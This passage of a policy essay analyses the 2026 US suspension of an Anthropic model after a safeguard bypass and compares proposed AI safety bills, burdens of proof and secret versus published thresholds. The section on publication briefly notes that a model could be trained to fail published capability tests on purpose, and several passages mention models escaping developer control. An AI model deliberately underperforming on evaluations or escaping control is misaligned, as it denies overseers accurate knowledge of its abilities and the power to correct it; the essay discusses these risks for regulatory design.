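A capability threshold also has to specify whether testers measure a model with or without its safeguards. Without them, Fable 5 would probably have crossed any sensible cyber threshold, because it is the public version of Mythos 5. The threshold would then require strong safeguards. A narrow gap in those safeguards would be a reason to repair them, and a gap would justify a suspension only if it gave users access to much of the model's underlying ability.

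Anthropic came close to a common-use argument when it objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable had been released only three days earlier, and the statement gives no figure for how many people had used it, so the phrase must mean that they could use it. If access is enough, Fable had at least a thousand times as many holders as the 200,000 stun-gun owners who satisfied Justice Alito, and it gained them before a legislature could have scheduled a hearing. The common-use test would protect Fable but not Mythos 5, which matches the outcome for the two models in July. But it would have protected Fable equally if the Amazon researchers had found a universal bypass, which would have made the model far more dangerous. In that case, the capability criterion would support an immediate suspension.

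Wide use can also be a reason to investigate a bypass faster, but it says little about whether the bypass is serious.

If the only question is what a model adds to attackers' existing capabilities, the public evidence favored Anthropic. The government did not disclose anything Fable could do for an attacker that other models could not.

The official's remark about hardening national security systems is an argument from novelty. Only this reason could justify holding back Fable even if its safeguards worked as well as Anthropic claimed, since the aim would be to prepare in case they failed. A restriction on this ground needs a list of repairs and an end date. The June order had directed agencies to take the first steps in defending their systems by July 2, a day after Fable returned. But the terms that the Atlantic Council describes concern Anthropic's conduct and include nothing about whether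 agencies had finished any repairs. It is therefore hard to tell whether the government lifted the controls because it was ready or because it had extracted promises from Anthropic.

### An unpublished framework

Agencies finished the framework in early August, and the White House has no plan to publish it. According to Axios, it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". In October, Conner described it as an open question who has access to the document and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework appears to have remained unpublished as of early December, but the administration has kept adding demands. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

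Secrecy most clearly harms planning. Tech Policy Press proposes checking whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can say what makes a model covered. A developer may learn the answer for its own model by asking the government. A bank deciding whether to build its fraud checks on that model has nobody to ask, and the Fable case shows that the bank could lose access to the model on a Friday evening.

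Secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether officials treat similar cases the same way. If the Commerce Department suspends one company's model but allows a competitor's equally capable one, the reason might be a test score, lobbying or a grudge. If the threshold were published, the disadvantaged company could at least cite it. The order states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court.

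Axios reports that the framework exempts open-weight models only after release, though some accounts describe a broader exemption. An American company might therefore still submit an open model for review before publishing it, but a Chinese company has no reason to. Open models have recently taken roughly four to seven months to match closed ones at hacking, and outsiders can't tell whether the secret benchmark accounts for this lag. If it doesn't, the government could hold back an American model after an equally capable one is free to download.

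The Congressional Research Service raises problems that would remain even if the government published everything. A major developer could decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Details of unreleased models would also be stored in federal computer systems, where they would attract thieves. The framework also leaves training unrestricted. Andrew Curran, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that restricting release does not slow training, so the gap between what companies have internally and what the public can use would widen.

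### Four drafts

Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set by statute. It later gave members of Congress its own draft bill. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and all other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend it.

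Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a developer's work on a model, its release or its internal use. The order would require a finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

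Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, proposed the SAFE AI Act, which shares its name with a different proposal by Senator Mark Warner. Hashim and colleagues consider their discussion draft the strongest of the bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. An emergency power would cover models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

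Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect make the administration's current practice official. Independent organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | What somebody has to show | Who decides | What happens if nobody acts |
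|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from one of three causes | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The model goes on sale |
| FRONTIER Act | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Secretary of Commerce | The model goes on sale |
| SAFE AI Act draft | That the model meets government standards; in an emergency, that it poses a "serious and immediate danger" | The Secretary of Commerce | The model goes on sale if it meets the standards |
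| MONITOR Act | That the model deserves approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The model stays off the market |

Based on the public facts, the June suspension would probably have failed the tests in Anthropic's draft and in the FRONTIER Act. A few minor, already known flaws fall far short of $1 billion in damage and hardly amount to an imminent catastrophe. But who makes the decision might matter more than how the tests are worded. The FRONTIER Act would leave the finding to the Secretary whose department issued the June directive, while Anthropic's draft would require him to persuade a judge.

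Anthropic's draft would thus have protected Anthropic. That doesn't make the draft wrong, but a company that has just lost a product for 19 days has an obvious reason to prefer a high bar for restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since gone further than the draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on November 30 he outlined legislation that would set mandatory safety thresholds, require independent tests, and let the government block models that testers consider unsafe. He also suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

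It is unclear from Baker Botts' summary whether the $1 billion damage condition applies to each incident or to all incidents combined, and the final text should specify which. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year, mostly through crimes that each do far less than $1 billion of damage. If a judge adds such crimes together, almost any capable assistant could meet the condition. But if a single incident has to reach $1 billion, a model that helped with a hundred thousand frauds of $50,000 each would not meet it, even though the damage would total $5 billion.

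The FRONTIER Act has a different gap, which is in the "critical safety incidents" it covers. The July summary of the bill, *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), lists incidents that include theft of a model's weights, loss of control and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A newly found way around a public model's safeguards doesn't seem to qualify until someone does serious harm with it. The bill might therefore not have required anyone to report the bypass that led to the Fable suspension, and officials would have depended, as in June, on somebody deciding to tell them.

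The SAFE draft deals with this better because government testers would already know the model when a report came in. But most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months. In February, the UK AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, models could handle tasks about 14 times as long in 18 months. Until then, the government would have the emergency power but little of the evidence that the rest of the bill would supply.

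The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would make review by the National Security Agency compulsory without requiring a finding of danger first. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but they could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

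None of these proposals will become law quickly. Bills that have not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but the Republican president, who calls AI doom a "hoax", will still be able to veto bills.

### Who has to prove it

Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government, because a party seeking a court order must ordinarily justify it. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to make a finding, but the practical burden then shifts to the developer, whose model is off the market and who must persuade a court that the Secretary acted unreasonably. Judges usually defer somewhat to officials on technical questions, especially when the officials cite national security. Licensing under the MONITOR Act puts the burden on the developer from the start. The SAFE draft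 divides the burden, since developers must meet the standards and the government must identify a danger before using its emergency power. Its sponsors promise due process, which could range from a letter to a full hearing.

How sure a judge or official should be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that a suspension costs users $20 million a day and lasts 19 days, for a total of $380 million, and that it would reliably prevent the harm. It is worth imposing if

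*p* × *H* > $380 million

where *p* is the probability that the harm would otherwise occur and *H* is its size. For a harm of $1 billion, *p* has to exceed 38 percent. For $100 billion, 0.38 percent is enough. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If a judge applied that standard to the disaster itself, she would refuse many suspensions that are worth their cost. Anthropic's draft avoids this by asking whether there is a foreseeable *risk* of harm, but Baker Botts reports no minimum probability. A judge could therefore read the draft as demanding a 1 percent chance or a 40 percent chance. A statute could set a lower minimum for larger harms.

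Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, which weakens the usual argument that an official should decide alone because it is faster. An order that a judge issues without hearing the other side generally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. With one extension, an order could have covered all 19 days of the Fable suspension. The government would have had to justify the suspension to a judge, who could have read classified evidence in private.

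Free-speech law offers a model for such a procedure. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should still include First Amendment protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set out the protections that apply when a state requires a licence to show a film. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the court must rule promptly. Under the MONITOR Act's approach, the developer would be in the position that film distributors were in before *Freedman*. A dangerous model can do more harm than a film, which is a reason to allow a longer restraint, but less clearly a reason never to require the government to prove its case.

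The developer has the test results and the records of misuse, while the government has intelligence about who is planning attacks. Requiring each side to produce its own evidence would be fairer than placing the whole burden of proof on either one. A developer that refused to hand over its test results would lose the benefit of the doubt, and so would a government that offered only a verbal description of a bypass.

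### Whether availability elsewhere is a defence

In June, Anthropic mainly argued that what the bypass had obtained was already available elsewhere. Baker Botts, Crowell & Moring, and Hashim and colleagues describe no such defence in any of the four proposals. A developer could still try to raise it. Under Anthropic's draft, it could say that its model does not pose the risk, because the attackers would succeed without it. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to persuade the Secretary of this. A licence applicant would have a harder time, since a regulator could reply that one unsafe product is no reason to approve another.

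One reading of Anthropic's argument is that suspending Fable was futile, because anyone who wanted this help could get it from GPT-5.5. That argument is weak, since GPT-5.5 was a hosted model that the same government could also have restricted, and two weeks later it did restrict GPT-5.5's successor. The argument would be much stronger if it concerned an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

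The argument may also mean that the help itself was harmless. GPT-5.5 found the same flaws with its safeguards working, and defenders asked it for this kind of help every day. If nobody considered that help dangerous on June 11, getting it from a different model on June 12 did not make it dangerous. This version of the argument does not depend on whether the government could restrict GPT-5.5, and it is hard to answer without evidence that Fable's bypass enabled anything more.

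A statute could accept both points. It could let a developer cite tools that nobody can withdraw as a reason not to restrict its model, but cite hosted models only as evidence of how much danger the government tolerates. The developer should have to name the tool and show that an attacker could get a similar result from it. The government could then reply with evidence of what the developer's model adds.

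### Publication and discretion

The best case for a secret and flexible standard is that published tests become less reliable over time. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to fail them on purpose, or to do badly on those tasks alone while keeping the general skill. A detailed list of dangerous abilities would also tell attackers what to look for. Nobody can list every danger in advance, and if a model did something alarming that the rules didn't cover, few people would want officials to wait for an amendment.

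Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes how an administration that says it opposes regulating AI has so far used its discretion to intervene company by company, without clear rules. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed. PYMNTS quotes him as calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Khan served the other party, but the timing supports his criticism, since the directive came 50 days before the deadline for the benchmark that was supposed to identify dangerous models.

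A published standard also makes companies safer, because a developer that knows how strong its safeguards must be can build them before launch. A developer that fears an unexplained letter will instead spend its effort on staying friendly with officials. After the Fable case, Anthropic knew that it should coordinate with the Commerce Department but not how strong a bypass would lead to another suspension, and its competitors knew even less.

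The two sides are partly talking about different things, because secrecy protects the test questions and a developer mainly needs to know the pass mark. Tech Policy Press's compromise, a public screen with secret tests, could therefore go further by having the government also publish the strength of safeguards it expects and the time it has to decide. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the June order builds what a workable compulsory system would need, a government benchmark that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The order does so only if the threshold doesn't depend solely on the judgment of the director of the National Security Agency at the time.

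The Secretary should still have some discretion in an emergency that the published standard did not foresee. Congress could let the Secretary act first, provided that the order expired after a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, unless a judge extended it. The Secretary would have to give the developer written reasons immediately and publish a version without the dangerous details soon afterwards. Under this rule, Anthropic would have known within hours what the government believed, and could have shown officials the comparison with GPT-5.5 before its customers lost nearly three weeks of use.
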